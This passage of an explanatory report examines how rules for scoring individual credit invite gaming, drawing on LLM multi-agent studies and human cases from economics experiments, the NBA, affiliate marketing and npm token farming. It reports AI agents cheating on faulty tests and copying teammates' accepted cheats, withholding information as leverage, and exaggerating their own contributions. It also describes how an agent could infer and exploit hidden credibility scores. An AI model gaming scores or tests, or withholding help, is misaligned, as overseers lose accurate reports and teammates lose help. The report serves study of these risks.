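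Human readers, like the simulated ones, preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them over the untrained model's in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons. The models competed for an audience and produced no joint result, so the experiment doesn't test a rule for dividing credit. But it does suggest that rewarding an agent for approval can change what it writes even when no one tells it to exaggerate.

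Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, instead told agents they were competing. Four leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) worked on a question over several rounds and could read one another's proposals. In the competitive version, each agent's instructions described a zero-sum game with one winner and included a warning that the platform would remove the loser. The instructions also told the agent to put the task first.

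A judge model rated the proposals for flattery, inflammatory language, attacks on other agents and *puffery* (exaggerating the value of one's own work). The over-competition score in the table combines these ratings. The last column gives the results when a fair judge also commented on the proposals after each round.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | One winner | One winner, fair judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
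| Factual questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Factual questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research questions: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research questions: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Competition had its largest effect on tasks without a single correct answer, where an agent has more room to argue that its own contribution matters most. In ordinary debates, the agents showed a little puffery and almost none of the other behaviours. A judge that favoured particular agents regardless of their answers encouraged flattery. The fair judge reduced over-competition on every task but halved accuracy on factual questions.

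The instructions made three changes at once by telling agents how they would win, setting them against one another and threatening them with removal. An evaluator who only announced a Shapley score, which allows several agents to do well together, might see much less puffery.

Agents may also overstate their contribution when no prize is at stake. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) measured how much of a shared outcome each agent in a pair attributed to itself. In one comparison, the agent that had chosen the safer location took 43.4 percent of the credit for successes and 43.0 percent of the blame for failures. The agent that had taken the greater risk claimed 65.6 percent of the credit and somewhat less of the blame. This kind of bias would matter in a scheme such as SEPO, where agents grade themselves and each other.

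### Withholding help

An agent can make its teammates look worse by not helping them. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether agents would share information when they lost nothing by sharing it. Ten copies of the same model each held different pieces of information and had tasks that required pieces held by others. Over 20 rounds, they could request and send any number of pieces. Each agent earned money only from its own completed tasks, but every agent had instructions to maximize the group's revenue.

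A simple program that requested everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 percent of that, o3-mini 50 percent and the more capable o3 only 17 percent. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. With the answers automated, o3 reached 95 percent, but it reached only 15 percent when the requests were automated and it had to answer them.

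This suggests that o3 could do the tasks but didn't share enough. Its private reasoning supports this: 39 percent of its recorded thoughts mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The explanation for o3-mini is less clear. It answered 95 percent of requests in the ordinary runs, yet its performance fell from 50 to 17 percent when the system made the requests, so the automatic requests may themselves have caused problems.

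Yadav and colleagues gave agents a bonus worth a tenth of a completed task for each piece of information they sent. The number of tasks o3 completed nearly tripled, while Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared most of what others asked for, completed 5 percent fewer. Some agents also began sending information that nobody had requested. The system ignored duplicates, so agents couldn't collect more bonuses by resending the same piece, as they could have if every message earned one.

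None of these agents could increase its own reward by withholding information. Scoring them by leave-one-out, or keeping only the best performers, would create an incentive to withhold it. The eight models in the experiment date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

### Learning to cheat from teammates

Agents can also learn from one another how to inflate a score. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents coding problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. Vaid told them not to write code tailored to particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could pass every test only by cheating. Most of the 17 experiments used a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

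Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then told another 68 lone agents, in one sentence, that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of these, 30 (44 percent) cheated, although the instructions still forbade it.

Seeing a teammate cheat successfully had a larger effect. Among agents whose shared record included a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only to a limited extent. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents who then saw them, 59 still cheated. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed agents a way to pass it.

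Agents sometimes kept cheating after the example was gone. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over the next three rounds, but stayed at 12 percent if honest agents posted warnings. No agents in these networks cheated on a second problem.

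Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The tasks were also all of one kind, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Vaid's agents inflated the measured result, and they had no individual credit to divide. But a shared record could also spread a way of gaming the division of credit. If it showed that an agent had earned more by entering under three names, the others would learn the method and that the evaluator had rewarded it. Correcting the score later might not stop the copying. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell only from 96 to 68 percent.

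### Hiding the scores

An evaluator could try to prevent gaming by keeping the scores secret. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, built a system that does this. After each question, it estimates how much each agent contributed to the answer, using either Shapley values or a judge model. It then updates the agent's credibility:

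new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

The reward is positive for a good answer and negative for a bad one, and η controls how quickly credibility changes. Agents with higher credibility have more influence on the next answer. When the judge model estimates the contributions, the agents don't see its scores, a precaution meant "to prevent strategic gaming".

In most tests with two honest agents and three saboteurs, the credibility scores improved the team's answers. On school mathematics problems, for example, they raised one team's accuracy from 65 to 75.5 percent. But Ebrahimi and colleagues told the saboteurs to introduce subtle errors and didn't ask them to raise their own scores. The researchers also didn't compare hidden scores with visible ones, so the results don't show whether hiding the scores helped.

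Secrecy would be hard to maintain over many tasks. An agent that compared its answers with the team's final ones could estimate how much weight the system gave it. One version of the system arranges agents in order of credibility, so an agent that knew its position would know its rank. It could then try different behaviour and see whether it moved up. An agent that guessed the formula would try to look influential when it expected the team to be right, and uninvolved when it expected a mistake.

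Agents don't need to guess the credit rule if they are trained on the credit it assigns. Park's agents never saw the rule, but training still updated their weights to favour behaviour that the judge gave too much credit. Keeping the rule secret doesn't stop an agent from using false names either, because it can add identities without knowing its score.

Hiding scores from agents also makes scoring errors harder to correct, because agents can't challenge scores they can't see. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced their judge with a weaker model, accuracy in one test fell by 54 percent. Yadav and colleagues hid other agents' earnings, along with public messages and each agent's notes on its own earlier reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini's output more than doubled, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15 percent. Because they removed all three together, the experiment doesn't show which one mattered.

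### False names and sabotage

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language-model agents scored by a credit rule will add identities or weaken the counterfactual team when they are able to. *Shapley-Coop*, in which agents negotiate over the proceeds of joint work, would be a natural setting for this test, but it reports only how well the agents cooperate and how closely their pay matches their contributions.

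The closest test of false names is a simulated used-car market in *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026). One dishonest seller operated several of the market's 12 seller accounts, advertised poor cars as good ones, and replaced any account whose reputation fell too low. The seller took less than 5 percent of the market's revenue with three false accounts and 10 to 17 percent with nine. Even with nine, its share of revenue was far below its share of the accounts, because buyers avoided many of the suspicious listings. The researchers assigned the extra accounts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model would create them to raise its score.

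Fake identities already affect the ratings of AI agents outside the laboratory. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a system for registering and rating agents on blockchains. On Ethereum, 81 percent of the validly registered agents that offered a service had received feedback the researchers linked to fake identities. Those ratings measure an agent's reputation, not its share of the credit for a team's work.

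A direct experiment would need tasks with hidden tests, so that agents couldn't gain by impressing a judge. Agents would be allowed to register helpers under new names and change a shared workspace. Some tasks would require every agent, and in others agents could replace one another. Researchers would score each agent's contribution by equal division, leave-one-out, Shapley or raw Banzhaf. They would explain the rule to some teams, keep it from others, and train a third group on the scores.

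Extra names alone wouldn't prove manipulation, because agents also create helpers to divide up work. To test for it, the researchers would have to compare how often agents split under different scoring rules. In a team of two that needs both members, an agent that splits into two names raises its total score under Shapley but not under raw Banzhaf, so agents that respond to the rule should split more often under Shapley.

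To detect sabotage, the researchers would run the team without agent A twice, once from the original workspace and once from the workspace A left behind. A worse result in the second run would show that A had made its teammates less able to work without it. This could happen by accident, so the researchers would compare how often it happens under leave-one-out and under equal division, where A gains nothing from such damage. If the damage occurred in 5 percent of runs under equal division and 20 percent under leave-one-out, about 75 runs under each rule would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

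## What people and firms did when individual credit was scored

Economists have run experiments in which people competing for a prize could sabotage one another. Experimenters can record every act of sabotage in a laboratory, which is not possible in real workplaces because saboteurs hide what they do.

### Sabotage for a prize

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, recruited 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt and put them in groups of four, each with one principal, who acted as employer, and three agents. Each group played 30 rounds. In every round the principal chose a total wage and how unequally to divide it. The agent with the highest output received the winner's prize, and the other two each received the loser's prize. The difference between the prizes, Δ, could be 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192 points, later converted into money.

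After seeing the offer, each agent chose an effort level e and a sabotage level s. An agent's output was its effort minus the other two agents' sabotage, plus a random number between −60 and 60. Effort cost the agent e²/70 points and sabotage cost s²/20, so sabotage cost more than the same amount of effort.

One unit of effort moves an agent one unit further ahead of both rivals. One unit of sabotage lowers both rivals by one, which has the same effect on the ranking. If all three agents behave alike, an extra unit of either raises the chance of winning by 1/120. A selfish agent keeps adding effort and sabotage until the expected gain equals the extra cost:

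Δ/120 = 2e/70, so e = 7Δ/24

Δ/120 = 2s/20, so s = Δ/12

Each agent then loses Δ/6 of its output to sabotage by its two rivals. In theory, sabotage therefore destroys four-sevenths of all effort, whatever the size of the prize.

The table shows how average behaviour changed at each prize difference, compared with equal pay.

| Prize difference | Effort | Sabotage | Output | Predicted output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
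| 48 | +7.1 | +4.4 | −1.5 | +6 |
| 96 | +13.4 | +5.3 | +2.8 | +12 |
| 144 | +17.6 | +6.4 | +4.9 | +18 |
| 192 | +20.9 | +8.2 | +4.7 | +24 |

Larger differences between prizes produced more effort and more sabotage. At the largest difference, rivals' extra sabotage cancelled more than three-quarters of each agent's extra effort, and the remaining increase in output was small enough to be due to chance. For each point of prize difference, sabotage rose about half as much as the theory predicted, and effort rose 38 percent as much.

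Some agents sabotaged their rivals even under equal pay, when doing so lost them points and couldn't win them anything. This sabotage averaged 5.7 units in the basic version of the experiment.

Agents in this game have a reason to sabotage each other because they are ranked. The group's output is the sum of the individual outputs, so an agent's own output doesn't depend on how much it sabotages others. That output equals both the agent's leave-one-out score and its Shapley value if the damage it did to others stays in place when it is removed from the calculation. If the principal had paid agents for their own output, they would have lost points by sabotaging others and gained nothing.

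Harbring and Irlenbusch also tried two changes that might reduce sabotage. The basic instructions used the neutral terms "number A" and "number B" for the agents' choices. A second version described an employer and employees, and called the destructive choice "sabotage". In a third version, all four players could send messages to the whole group.

| Version | Sabotage, all rounds | Sabotage, rounds with a prize | Output, all rounds |
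| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral wording | 9.5 | 11.0 | 15.4 |
| Workplace wording | 7.1 | 9.9 | 20.8 |
| Group chat | 4.4 | 8.2 | 34.7 |

The workplace wording reduced sabotage mostly when people had nothing to gain from it. Under equal pay, average sabotage fell from 5.7 to 2.3, but in rounds with a prize the drop was too small to rule out chance. The wording also changed several labels at once, so the word "sabotage" may not account for the whole effect.

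Chat had a larger effect, partly because it changed what principals offered. With chat, principals chose equal pay in 60 percent of rounds, compared with 29 percent without it, and agents responded with more effort. Sabotage also fell in rounds with a prize. In the last round, however, chat made no detectable difference to effort or sabotage, which suggests that agents had been keeping their agreements because they would meet again.

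When the principal doubled the total wage, effort rose by about 9 units and sabotage stayed the same. Harbring and Irlenbusch's explanation is that agents wanted to repay a generous employer. Working harder did this and also improved their chances of winning, whereas giving up sabotage would have reduced them.

The experimenters controlled the wording and the chat, but the principals chose the prizes. A principal might have offered a large prize because the group was already working badly, so the figures for prize size are weaker evidence of cause than the comparison between versions of the experiment. Football offers some support from outside the laboratory. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe a study by Garicano and Palacios-Huerta of a change in FIFA's rules that increased the reward for winning. Attacking play and signs of sabotage, such as yellow cards, both tended to increase compared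 with the same teams' matches in a competition whose rewards hadn't changed.

### Misreporting a rival's work

*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) studied a milder form of sabotage than destroying a colleague's output, in which workers could lie about what their rivals had produced. In sessions of eight, 160 students spent 30 minutes printing letters and stuffing them into hand-addressed envelopes. Each student then counted everyone else's envelopes and rated their quality from 0 to 1, as did a supervisor. To find out who had lied, the researchers hired a US Postal Service letter carrier to count and rate all the envelopes independently.

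Under the piece rate, students earned $1 for each envelope, multiplied by its quality rating. In the tournaments, the student with the highest-rated output also won $25, more than twice what an average student earned from the envelopes. In one tournament, a student's result depended only on the supervisor's assessment. In the other, it was the average of the supervisor's assessment and those of all seven rivals.

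| Pay | Envelopes | Adjusted for quality | Adjusted output according to rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, supervisor decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, rivals' reports count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The first two columns use the letter carrier's figures. When the supervisor decided the bonus, it raised output by about one envelope per person. When rivals' reports counted, students produced less than they had with no bonus. False reports don't reduce actual output, so the loss came from students doing less and poorer work.

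Carpenter and colleagues attribute the drop in output to discouragement. In the tournament where rivals' reports counted, only 60 percent of students said they had expected honest counts, compared with 89 percent across the whole experiment. The drop disappears once the analysis accounts for this expectation. But students answered the question at the end of the session, after assessing their rivals. Those who said they had expected honest counts had also undercounted others less, so some of the rest may have assumed that others were as dishonest as they were.

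The evidence that the bonus caused the lying is stronger. When students were paid a piece rate that rivals' reports could affect, the results didn't differ significantly from those under the ordinary piece rate. The lying therefore required both the power to lower a rival's score and a prize for finishing ahead. The researchers didn't vary the size of the bonus, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a larger one would have led to more lying.

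Students undercounted the output of those who were ahead of them. The researchers estimate that when a rival had produced four more envelopes than a student, the student reported a lead of only three. Students underrated the quality of one another's work more generally, and quality is harder to check. They did this even when only the supervisor's assessment counted, so competition alone may have affected their judgment.

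### Long shots that count against the shooter

Professional basketball shows what happens when a scoring rule changes. With a second or two left in a quarter, a player around half the court away from the basket can throw the ball at it, a shot known as a heave. According to the Denver sports outlet DNVR, NBA players have made 239 of 6,413 shots (3.7 percent) from beyond the halfway line since the 2013–14 season. A successful heave is worth three points, and a miss does the team very little harm because the quarter is over.

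Until 2025, a miss did cost the player, because it lowered his shooting percentage. If a player makes a share p of his n shots so far, and a heave succeeds with probability q, one more heave changes his expected percentage by:

(q − p) / (n + 1)

For a player who has made 40 percent of 300 three-point attempts, that is a loss of 0.12 percentage points per heave. Ten heaves would lower his percentage to about 38.8.

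Many players protected their shooting percentages by delaying these shots until after the buzzer. NBC Sports' *NBA will no longer count end-of-quarter heaves as a shot attempt* describes players who took a dribble and hesitated just long enough to still be holding the ball when the buzzer sounded, so that the shot wouldn't count. Denver centre Nikola Jokić didn't delay, and he attempted 22 heaves in 2024–25, more than anyone else, and made two. Yardbarker (2025) calculates that adjusting for them would raise his three-point percentage from 41.7 to 44.3. Players have reason to care about such differences because many negotiate bonuses tied to individual statistics.

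Fox Sports' *NBA 'Heave Rule' Allows Deep End-of-Quarter Shots Without Hurting Percentages* (2025) reports that on September 10, 2025, the league's board of governors changed how these shots are recorded. A missed heave now counts as a missed attempt for the team but not for the player. The rule covers shots from the backcourt, at least 36 feet from the basket, in the last three seconds of the first three quarters. A made heave still counts for the player, so each attempt slightly raises his expected percentage, by q(1 − p)/(n + 1), where q is his chance of making the heave, p is his current shooting percentage and n is his number of recorded attempts.

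By the end of November 2024, players had attempted 151 heaves that season and made three. By the same point in 2025, under the new rule, they had attempted 294 and made seven, according to league data that DNVR obtained. The NBA's development league tested the rule a season earlier and recorded a 44 percent increase.

These are before-and-after comparisons, so other factors could have contributed, such as publicity around the change or coaches telling players to shoot. But the effect appeared in two leagues, and players gave the explanation themselves. Toronto forward Ochai Agbaji said that "everyone has individual goals", and that a heave no longer felt like a wasted shot. Some of the increase may come from players releasing the same shots a moment earlier, because the count excluded shots released after the buzzer. That still helps the team, since only a shot released in time can score.

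After the change, individual misses no longer add up to the team's misses. Shooting percentage also no longer distinguishes a player who takes every heave and misses from one who never tries. The benefit to teams was small, because the four additional successful shots were worth 12 points across the whole league.

### Arriving last in advertising

Online shops often pay a commission to whoever sent them a customer, and under the last-click rule all of it goes to the owner of the last link the customer used. For example, a video creator's review might persuade 60 of every 100 viewers to buy a product. If a browser extension then offers those viewers a coupon at the checkout, the discount might raise sales to 80, though nobody would buy without the review.

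| Rule | Sales credited to the creator | Sales credited to the extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last click | 0 | 80 |
| Leave-one-out | 80 | 20 |
| Shapley | 70 | 10 |
| Equal division | 40 | 40 |

If the extension finds no coupon, it adds no sales, so leave-one-out and Shapley both give it no credit. Last click would still credit it with all 60 sales if its link was the last one used.

Ron Berman's *Beyond the Last Touch* (2018) models an advertiser whose ads reach customers through several publishers. Under last-touch credit, the publisher that reaches a customer last also gets credit for what the others did, which gives publishers too strong an incentive to show ads. This often lowers the advertiser's profit, and dividing credit by the Shapley value tends to leave the advertiser better off. This is a theoretical result, not a measurement of how much credit real publishers take from one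 another.

The most public dispute of this kind is about Honey, a coupon extension owned by PayPal. In December 2024, a YouTube creator known as MegaLag alleged that Honey replaced creators' affiliate links with its own at checkout, sometimes even when it had found no discount. PayPal replied that Honey follows industry rules and practices, including last-click attribution. Other creators filed class actions against PayPal in federal court in California, arguing that Honey had taken commissions they had earned. In March 2025, Google tightened its rules so that Chrome extensions may add affiliate links only when the user gets a direct benefit, such as a discount.

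PayPal's reply doesn't show how much Honey contributed to the sales, because an extension can follow the last-click rule exactly without adding any sales. Honey's timing doesn't show this either, because checkout is both the best moment to collect the last click and the moment when a shopper most needs a coupon. A shop could measure the contribution by switching the extension off for a random half of its users and comparing sales between the two halves. The difference would be the extension's leave-one-out score.

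### Empty packages for tokens

Programmers often reuse packages, which are pieces of software that others have published. A package's dependencies are the other packages it needs to run. The tea.xyz project set out to reward developers of open-source packages with a cryptocurrency, using each package's place in the network of dependencies to measure its importance. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, anyone can publish a package and declare that it depends on another. Developers can therefore raise their own scores by publishing new packages that list their existing ones as dependencies.

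PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, shows how vulnerable such scores can be. In a simple version, each of N packages starts with a score of 0.15/N and passes on 85 percent of its total score, split equally among the packages it depends on. The table gives scores in units of 1/N for a developer who adds 100 empty packages.

| What the developer publishes | Score of the main package | Total for all the developer's packages |
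| --- | --- | --- |
| One package that nobody uses | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| The same, plus 100 empty packages that depend on it | 12.9 | 27.9 |
| The same, but the main package also depends on the empty ones | 46.5 | 101 |

In the last row, the dependencies form a loop, so none of the score leaves the developer's packages. The total score of the 101 packages is 101/N, the same as under equal division.

Sonatype, a software security company, reported about 15,000 packages linked to tea.xyz rewards in April 2024. Amazon's researchers deployed a new detection rule on October 24, 2025, and had found more than 150,000 such packages by November 12, according to AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* (2025). These are detection dates, so they don't show how quickly the packages appeared. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered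 Campaign* notes that earlier reports had identified roughly 80,000 packages from just 18 accounts, an average of more than 4,000 each.

The packages had little or no original code. Automated tools generated them under predictable names, and many depended on one another in circles. They contained no overtly harmful code, but AWS classed them as malicious because they clutter the registry and use up its storage and bandwidth. On average within 30 minutes of each report, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, gave the packages identifiers that other companies could use to block them.

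The packages included a configuration file named tea.yaml, which links a package to the cryptocurrency wallet that should receive its rewards. This is good evidence of the motive, because a developer who only wanted to fill npm with junk would have had no use for the file. The case shows that people tried to inflate their scores on a large scale, but AWS doesn't estimate how much they earned. The flood of packages continued despite any changes made to the scheme after the first reports in 2024.

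### Restraint and scale

Sorting the cases by manipulation also shows how much the evidence about cause varies.

| Manipulation | Case | Evidence that the scoring rule caused it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage | Destroying output or misreporting it in tournaments | Experimenters controlled whether there was a bonus and whether rivals could affect the scores |
| Favouring what the score shows | Avoiding heaves in the NBA | Attempts nearly doubled when misses stopped counting against players |
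| Favouring what the score shows | Taking the last click before a sale | Disputed in Honey's case, because a coupon is also most useful at the checkout |
| False names | Publishing empty packages for tea.xyz rewards | The packages contained files that claimed the reward |

Unlike the rest, the NBA players protected their scores by leaving something undone. An agent in a team could similarly decline a risky subtask because a failure would appear under its name. Such avoidance fits the multitask problem, but it is harder to detect than padding because it leaves no extra messages or packages.

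People in the laboratory lied much less than they could have. In the envelope tournament where rivals' reports counted, a student could do no better than report zero for all seven rivals. Students did this in only 9 of about 280 reports, though fewer than half of the reports matched the letter carrier's count. Some students lied a little, and many understated the quality of their rivals' work, where a lie was easier to excuse.

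Such restraint offers less protection in an open registry. A student who reported zero for a rival could lower the average assessment of that rival's output by at most an eighth, because seven other assessments also counted. npm had no comparable limit on the effect of one dishonest publisher, and the honesty of other publishers did not stop 18 accounts from producing tens of thousands of packages.
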